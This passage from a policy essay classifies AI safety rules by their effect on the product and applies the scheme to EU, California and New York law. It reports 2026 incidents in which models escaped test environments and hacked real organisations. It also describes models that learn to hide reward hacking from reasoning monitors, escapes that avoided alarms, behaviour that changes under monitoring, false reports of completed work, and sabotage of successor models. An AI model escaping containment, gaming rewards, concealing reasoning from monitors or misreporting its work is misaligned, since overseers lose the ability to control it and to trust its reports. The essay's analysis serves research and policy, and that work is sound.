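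| Log staff sessions and search the logs for misuse | Process rule without product effects | Process rule without product effects, unless the findings lead to retraining | Process rule without product effects, unless the findings lead to retraining of the sold version |
| Test the model before staff use it widely | Assessment duty | Assessment duty | Assessment duty |

The refusal rule changes class twice, although its wording stays the same. In April nobody outside the company has the model, and customers who get it in July can't tell whether it already refused in April. But the April refusal training probably carries over into the weights that go on sale, so without that training customers would get a different model. From July, customers can test for themselves whether the model refuses.

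Monitoring during the April stage can also change the product customers receive. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, and a growing number of staff used the model. If a developer monitors such use and finds a fault, it can train the fault out before release.

At the July stage, the internal model may be less safe than the sold one, even though both have the same name and weights. Overlooking this is the usual mistake. A refusal rate in the system card may describe only the version with filters, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a helpful-only version that can start training runs.

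### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU's AI Act is rooted in product safety law, and many of its duties begin when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Whether the Act applies to an internal model can therefore depend on whether staff count as recipients.

Pistillo's case for coverage starts with Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define supply, but other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available. On this reading, even an American developer puts a system into service when it lets staff in its EU offices use it. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't require outside users either.

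Pistillo describes three other ways the Act could apply to internal use. First, it covers "deployers" in the EU, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Second, it covers companies elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU, such as when colleagues in Europe use research produced by a lab's internal system in California. Third, one could read "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines seem to support this reading, since they list use in "internal processes" as an example. But Pistillo doubts that this is the phrase's natural meaning, and it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

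These arguments mostly concern AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. But the duties to evaluate and secure the most powerful models fall on providers of general-purpose models, and for those models the Act mentions only placing on the market. To extend these duties to internal models, Pistillo cites Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which states that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This would cover most internal models, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company. Kwon and Casper agree, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's paper, so they add little independent support.

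Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable ones, which pose the greater risk.

The main arguments against coverage come from two exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". AI companies call much of their work research, so the exemption could be very wide. Pistillo reads it narrowly because of the word "sole", since a model that also writes code for the company's products has a second purpose. Recital 25 keeps any other system that may be used for research within the Act, and it exempts product-oriented research only until the system goes on the market or into service.

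Pistillo separates scientific from product-oriented research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats research as scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work on developing a product or improving its production is product-oriented. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it would be exempt, but a model that helps build its successors generally would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits, because pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made for scientific reasons can still end up in the next commercial model.

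Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A company could argue that this excludes everything before public release. Pistillo replies that internal deployment also counts as putting a system into service, so the exclusion ends once staff have the system for their own use. In practice, it can be hard to tell when that happens. When Anthropic's staff used snapshots of Opus 4.6 during its training, they were arguably deploying and developing the model at once.

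Recital 97 contains another obstacle, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that drafts meeting minutes might qualify, but a coding model at Anthropic probably would not, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code.

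Pistillo concludes that coverage remains an open question, which seems right. The argument about systems follows the text closely. The argument about general-purpose models is weaker because it depends on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but can't override one.

Coverage might also give regulators less information than expected. Kwon and Casper point out that a Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market, so for internal-only models they expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level safety framework. This is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of the Recital 97 argument, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe a Model Report as well.

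### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument by explicitly covering internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, a large developer must describe in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". Every quarter it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

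These are assessment and disclosure duties. SB 53 does not itself limit which version staff may use or what an internal model may do, so any such limits have to come from the developer's framework.

The law also doesn't define when internal use becomes extensive, for example whether this depends on how many people use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on it. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. The public learns even less, because a developer has to publish a transparency report only once it makes a model available to a third party.

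New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions on internal use in the form that Kwon and Casper analysed in January 2026. It leaves "extensive" use undefined as well. The main differences are elsewhere:

- Large developers must register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. California has no such register.
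- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- The act has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections.
- It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

New York learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they use internally. Registration still solves a problem that Kwon and Casper consider basic: a regulator can't ask for documents about a model if it doesn't know the developer exists.

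The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would also ban non-compliant deployment, but it defines deployment to cover only access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that used a model only internally could therefore refuse the request without breaking the ban.

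### The 2026 incidents and the EU's response

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's latest public model, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests because the test measured how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

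Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own tests, which covered more than 141,000 runs according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

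The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. It had evidently kept usable records of the first incident for about three months without anyone recognising what they contained. So it matters whether a rule requires a company only to keep logs or also to search them.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. It can evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. The Next Web reports that it can also fine the model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents, but it found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

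Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the AI Office's requests in October. They covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Containment and monitoring are process rules without product effects, and external evaluation is an assessment duty. The AI Office had to ask because it couldn't have found the answers by using ChatGPT or Claude.

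The European Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models. The experts raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, and the delay at Anthropic makes that plausible.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. His argument is essentially the one from Article 2(8).

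An unnamed Commission official accepted part of it, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy, but its basis in the Act is less clear. Pistillo's four routes depend on who supplies the system and where someone uses it or its output, not on where a model does damage.

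The Commission may have a better argument about the models that were on sale. Once the Act covers one of the most powerful models, the provider must assess and reduce serious risks over the model's whole life, including development before release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.7. For these models, the Commission might not need to show that internal use is a form of putting into service, but it would need that argument, or the one about escape, for the two models with no customers.

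OpenAI could reply that no customer had received the version of Sol it tested, which had reduced refusals, so the test came before any release of that version. If each version is a separate model, the testing exclusion may apply. But the EU's Code of Practice uses a broader definition that generally counts the versions together. Under that definition, OpenAI was testing a model it already sold, unless the test took place before Sol's release.

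Other laws apply whether or not a model is on the market. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. A regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has set out the procedure since August, including the companies' right to respond to preliminary findings.

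A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Its questions include whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer would matter a good deal if the Commission relies on the argument about the EU market.

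## Training rules that change the finished model

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though they appeared to understand their safety instructions. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can produce this behaviour. A developer rewards a model for finishing a task and penalises it when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Because the monitor misses some violations, the model can learn to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around.

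Rules about training are process rules, but unlike rules about guards or whistleblowers, they can change the model the customer gets. Examples include rules on penalising a model's written reasoning, removing dangerous material from its training data, and training it to follow a written statement of values.

### Penalties on a model's written reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have another AI model read it for signs of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, shows a model that was supposed to fix a small software project but whose chain of thought showed "reward hacking", which means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A coding model might, for example, alter the tests rather than repair the program.

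A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Baum's argument is about which of these earns more reward on average. Suppose success earns 1 point and getting caught taking a shortcut loses 2. The model succeeds 40% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it takes a shortcut, so honest work earns 0.4 points on average. If the monitor catches half the shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 points, which is less than honest work. If the monitor catches only a fifth, a shortcut earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points, which is more. A model that learns not to mention its shortcuts can therefore reduce the share that are caught until they earn more than honest work again.

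Google has evidence of this from an accident in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on that model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full safety report. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair measure of cheating, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end.

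In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier model. Even in this run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so a monitor reading the reasoning would still have been useful.

### Wording a rule about reasoning

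A ban on penalties is difficult to write because other kinds of training can also put pressure on a model's reasoning. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes rewarding only what the model does during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and never looking at its reasoning. The speaker concedes, however, that an earlier step, in which the model learned from written examples, put some pressure on the reasoning.

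Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning unintentionally. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. For example, reasoning can leak into the text a grader sees, and because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, training on one can affect the other. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a "KL penalty", a common setting that discourages a model from moving too far from its starting point. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. It is unclear whether a ban on "penalising reasoning" would cover such a setting, which does not depend on whether the model admits to cheating.

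A ban on all training that affects the reasoning would go too far, because it would prohibit training that makes models easier to monitor as well as training that makes them harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other researchers might have given up on, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case.

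### How much written reasoning still reveals

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that the opportunity to read a model's reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

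According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

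Monitors that check only a model's actions can also fail. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

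OpenAI's research also suggests that training affects how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that predict text better before any further training are better at silent reasoning, and some changes to the network's design also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase control over written reasoning. By contrast, OpenAI had found in March 2026 that models had surprisingly little such control, and that it fell quickly with more post-training. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

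A company could therefore obey a ban on penalties and still sell a model whose reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, because the company has become better at pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' text prediction relates to their silent reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a fuller set of disclosures, with an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. If several indicators look bad, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Both proposals would create disclosure duties like one that already exists in Europe. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers report to the AI Office on whether a model can be monitored, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears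 to think without showing its work*.

### Sorting the reasoning rule

A rule against penalising the reasoning fails Step 2 because customers of a hosted model often can't read the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let others observe, reports that OpenAI shows customers summaries rather than the original text. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary for some models, but Fable and Mythos omit the reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists protecting the exact reasoning as a defence against competitors who copy a model's abilities.

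The full text wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model that rarely mentions shortcuts may rarely take them or may have learned not to mention them.

Google's experiment suggests that the rule passes Step 3, because a model trained with the penalty behaves differently. The rule is therefore a process rule with product effects. The evidence is strongest for an open-weight model, because users can read all of its reasoning. For a hosted model that hides its reasoning, the class depends more on whether the penalty also changes the model's final output, and one small run is weak evidence that it does. The sorter should record this doubt beside the class.

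### Removing dangerous material from training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter first searched documents for suspicious terms, then had a small language model judge the documents that contained them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

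The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than the unfiltered models but performed as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge through further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, so filtering may offer less protection when a model has access to a search engine.

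Frontier models are much larger than these, and a larger model might work out the missing facts from the science that remains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide some evidence against this. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. Filtering worked better as the models grew, and for the largest it reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. Those models were still small, and medicine is a much broader subject than nerve agents or pathogens.

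A filtering rule is a process rule that also changes the product, but customers of a hosted model may never notice the change. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous virus, a filtered model and an unfiltered one can give the same refusal, and the difference appears only when somebody gets past it.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test it more thoroughly, by retraining it on dangerous text and measuring how quickly it learns. A rule that the model must withstand 300 million tokens of such training would therefore set a product attribute for an open-weight model. However, the examiner would have to collect the dangerous text and might end up with a dangerous model, so a regulator might well prefer to inspect the filter.

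### Training on a written statement of values

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which is separate from the lists of permitted and forbidden content it uses for its classifiers. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and sets firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, and later versions of Claude learn from both.

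Training a model on written principles can change its behaviour. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles, then trained it on the revisions and on an AI model's ratings. Human evaluators judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings alone. The 2026 constitution is longer and quite different, so the experiment is better evidence for the general method than for the current text.

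A requirement to train a model on the developer's published values is a process rule that affects the product. Publishing the values is a disclosure duty. A refusal rule taken from the published constitution is a product attribute, but much of the constitution concerns judgement in unforeseen situations, which no list of test questions can cover.

The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says it also has specialised models that don't fully fit the document. So a buyer of a specialised model can't assume that it had the same training. Asking the model won't help much, because a model can describe a document that had little influence on its behaviour. Mythos is arguably not a general-access model, because only vetted customers can use it, but it shares an underlying model with Fable and presumably had the same training. A model made for a single government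 agency might not have had that training. Anyone classifying this practice should name the exact model in Step 1, and a legislator who wants the rule to cover specialised models has to write that into the law.

### Why drug law regulates the factory

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem, because tests on a sample can miss faults in the rest of a batch. In the United States, a medicine is legally adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the medicine itself. The Food and Drug Administration explains that a manufacturer may test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because testing destroys them. Patients can't see or taste most faults, so the regulator also inspects the factory. Food regulators likewise set rules on how canneries heat their products, because a sample could miss a few cans containing botulism bacteria.

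The parallel holds better for the conclusion than for the reasons. All copies of a model's weights are identical, so an examiner needs to test only one, but can't test it in every situation in which people will use it. In both cases a test can miss a real difference in the product, so a regulator who cares about that difference may have to regulate how the product is made.

| What the regulator wants | A rule about the product | What a test could miss | A rule about the method |
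|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that reveals shortcuts | The model must mention 90% of the shortcuts it takes | Shortcuts that nobody noticed | Don't penalise the model for what it writes in its reasoning |
| Ignorance of biological weapons | The model must score no better than chance on a test of the subject | A model that hides what it knows | Remove the material from the training data |
| Good judgement in new situations | The model must follow the published values in a set of test cases | Situations outside the set | Train the model on the published values |

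### Would better tests make these rules unnecessary?

Rules about methods go out of date. A law requiring Anthropic's first classifier design, for example, would have been outdated within a year. Such rules can also require a method that doesn't work. If examiners could measure the attribute directly, a legislator could set the required result and let developers find the cheapest way to reach it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually let examiners make that measurement. Bakker and Anwar found that their training helped both probes of a model's internal activity and monitors that read its reasoning predict unsafe answers.

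This argument is strongest for data filtering, where retraining the model is already a reasonable test for anyone who has the weights. It is weaker for the reasoning rule, because the penalty damages the reasoning that examiners would want to read to find out whether a model cheats. Tests may also get worse. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to monitor in use. AISI has since found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

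Better interpretability would not turn every training rule into a product rule. Probes need access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model don't have. A regulator could use them inside the company, but it would still be inspecting the producer rather than the product customers receive. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce the ability to scrutinise them. If legislators agree, they will probably need rules about methods for some time, and should review each one as the tests improve.

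### "Not detectable today" does not mean "no effect"

A training rule may change the finished model in ways that no existing test measures. The typical error is to classify a rule as having no product effects because the available tests find no difference between two models. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning when it was released, but nobody outside Google knew this because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

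The error matters for predicting which rules will spread. Foreign buyers won't pay extra for a difference they can't detect, so they put little pressure on other developers to copy the practice. They may still benefit from it, because a developer that filters its training data to satisfy one country would have to train a second model from scratch to sell an unfiltered one elsewhere, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Training on a statement of values comes later and costs less to vary, so a developer could more easily drop it for a particular market or customer.

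## Models that help build other models

Earlier Claude models help train later ones to follow Claude's constitution by writing training examples and ranking possible answers. A model used this way is a production tool, but its developer may also be selling it. Its honesty, for example, can then be a product attribute for its own buyers and part of the production process for buyers of the later model.

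### Four ways a model shapes its successor

AI now writes much of the software used in training, which loads the data, runs the calculations and adjusts the weights. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results help compare models, but they don't measure how much faster Anthropic trains the models it releases.

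A mistake in this software can change the finished model. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning came from a mistake in a training setup, and a model that writes such setups could make a similar mistake.

An older model can also write the text that a newer one learns from, such as worked solutions or conversations in which an assistant behaves well. The newer model picks up habits from these examples, including bad ones.

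Older models also grade answers. During reinforcement learning, the new model attempts a task many times, and something has to score each attempt. A simple program can check a sum, but advice to a patient needs a judge, which is often another model. Training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, so if the judge gives flattering answers higher scores, the new model learns to flatter.

Finally, older models help test the new one and the software behind it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

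For a buyer of the new model, a rule requiring people to check AI-written training code, examples or grades is a process rule with product effects. A rule requiring people to check AI-run tests is an assessment duty, though a bad test can do as much harm as a bad grade by letting a faulty model go on sale.

### How much of the work AI already does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the company's stock market filing, puts the share at 90%. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

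In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research and development, including work beyond coding, is done by AI. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of that work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August but did none of it fully autonomously.

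IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude studied how the company did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken them over, on a scale similar to the one for self-driving cars.

So Claude models graded the work of Claude models. If the rater was too generous, the 26% figure is too high. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor figures like this one from inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

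OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well its agents complete research tasks that staff hand to them. Working without help, the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This success rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of the company's work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents' success varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

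AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

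Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's own performance towards that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

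Developers want models to play a larger part in building other models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing as putting "closing the loop", or having models improve their successors, at the core of its business plan. On that reading, Claude's use as a production tool matters to Anthropic at least as much as any single product.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

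*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) casts doubt on whether developers can keep an older model's faults out of their training data by deleting every passage that shows them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. Nothing in the lists mentioned cats. The researchers then trained a second model, the student, on the lists alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats, and it could be as enthusiastic about them as the teacher.

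Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Cloud and colleagues also reported that a misaligned teacher could pass on its bad behaviour in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats.

They think the trait comes from small changes to the teacher's weights, which also slightly alter the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers most easily by changing in the same direction, so it acquires the trait too. They did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so it is a bigger concern for a developer that makes two versions of one base model than for one that trains each generation from scratch.

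The later paper *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* questions how general the effect is. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of extra ones. If that is right, a developer that trains all of a model's weights may face little risk from it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service for customising models works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

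The dispute over whether traits can pass between models through unrelated data affects which rules are worth writing. "Delete any AI-written example that shows dishonesty" and "use only honest models to write examples" are both process rules that affect the new model's attributes. If traits can pass this way, a developer could follow the deletion rule perfectly and still transfer the dishonesty to the new model.

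### One property across two generations

Suppose a developer trains a coding model, N, to report truthfully what it has done. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at this than its predecessor. For a customer who buys N, a rule requiring this training is a process rule with product effects. The resulting honesty is a product attribute, because when N reports that it has tested a program, the customer can look for the test results.

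The developer then uses N to grade practice answers from its next model, N+1. Some of these answers falsely state that a program works, and N is supposed to run each program before grading the answer. As in Baum's argument about monitors, the result depends on how many false reports N catches and penalises. N+1 learns to report failures if N runs most of the programs, but learns to report false successes if N runs only a few and falsely claims to have run the rest.

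When model N helps build model N+1, N's honesty becomes a condition of producing N+1, and a customer who buys only N+1 can't observe it. Even a customer who buys both can't tell whether N graded N+1, or whether the developer used a version of N that isn't for sale.

Here are four rules sorted for each model:

| Rule | When the product is N | When the product is N+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Train N to report its work truthfully | Process rule with product effects | Process rule with product effects |
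| N must report its work truthfully | Product attribute | Process rule with product effects |
| Use only a truthful model to grade N+1 | Process rule without product effects | Process rule with product effects |
| Test N's honesty before it grades anything | Assessment duty | Assessment duty |

The wording of the rule in the second row stays the same, but its classification changes from product attribute to process rule. An entry such as "honesty: product attribute" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model. The right-hand column assumes that N helps to train N+1. If it doesn't, the first two rules have no effect on N+1.

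The grades N gives are part of N+1's training, so the effect of N's honesty on N+1 counts under Step 3. The indirect effects that Step 3 leaves out are ones such as a security budget that takes money from training.

The overlap can also improve production without any law. Customers who want an honest coding model push the developer to make N honest, which gives N+1 a more honest grader. This benefit disappears if the developer grades with an internal version that never received the honesty training. Customer pressure does much less for weight security.

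### Comparison with machine tools

Machine tools also have two roles. A lathe shapes a piece of metal by spinning it against a cutting edge. A lathe manufacturer sells lathes to workshops and also uses lathes to make parts for new ones. A workshop can judge a lathe's accuracy by measuring what it cuts, so accuracy is a product attribute. When the manufacturer uses a lathe to make parts for a new one, the older lathe's accuracy is a condition of production. If the older lathe cuts slightly inaccurately, the new one may have the same error.

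The lathe analogy illustrates well how the classes change with the product boundary, but it understates how hard inherited faults are to find in AI. A workshop can measure a new lathe's important dimensions in an afternoon, but no short list of measurements covers a model's behaviour, and a fault may appear only in a situation that nobody tested.

Toolmakers also have references that don't depend on the old machine. They can make a flat metal plate without having one to copy, by rubbing three plates together in pairs and scraping down the high spots until every pair fits, which happens only when all three are flat. If a developer uses one Claude model to write the training data, another to grade the answers and a third to test the result, agreement among them doesn't guarantee that the result is sound, because all three may share a fault.

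Unlike a lathe, a model used to build other models might hide its errors from the inspector if training has given it a reason to, and it may also be doing the inspecting.

### Models that could influence their successors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses this danger in a row headed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The row covers systems that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to pursue goals autonomously and to deceive. It applies once such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic expects the row to apply mainly to models that AI companies use extensively themselves. These models may be able to manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

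The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may be simple and rest mostly on what the models can't do. As the models improve, it will probably need some combination of four kinds of support. Sorted for a buyer of the successor model, they fall into different classes:

- Dividing up the work, restricting access and reviewing code, so that a model has few chances to interfere, are process rules with product effects. They matter to the buyer if they keep sabotage out of the successor.
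- Testing whether a model is able to carry out sabotage that nobody would notice is an assessment duty.
- Monitoring or restricting what models do inside the company is a process rule, with product effects if it protects the successor's training.
- Gathering evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage its users is an assessment duty.

For a buyer of the older model, the first and third kinds usually have no product effects, because that model is already finished.

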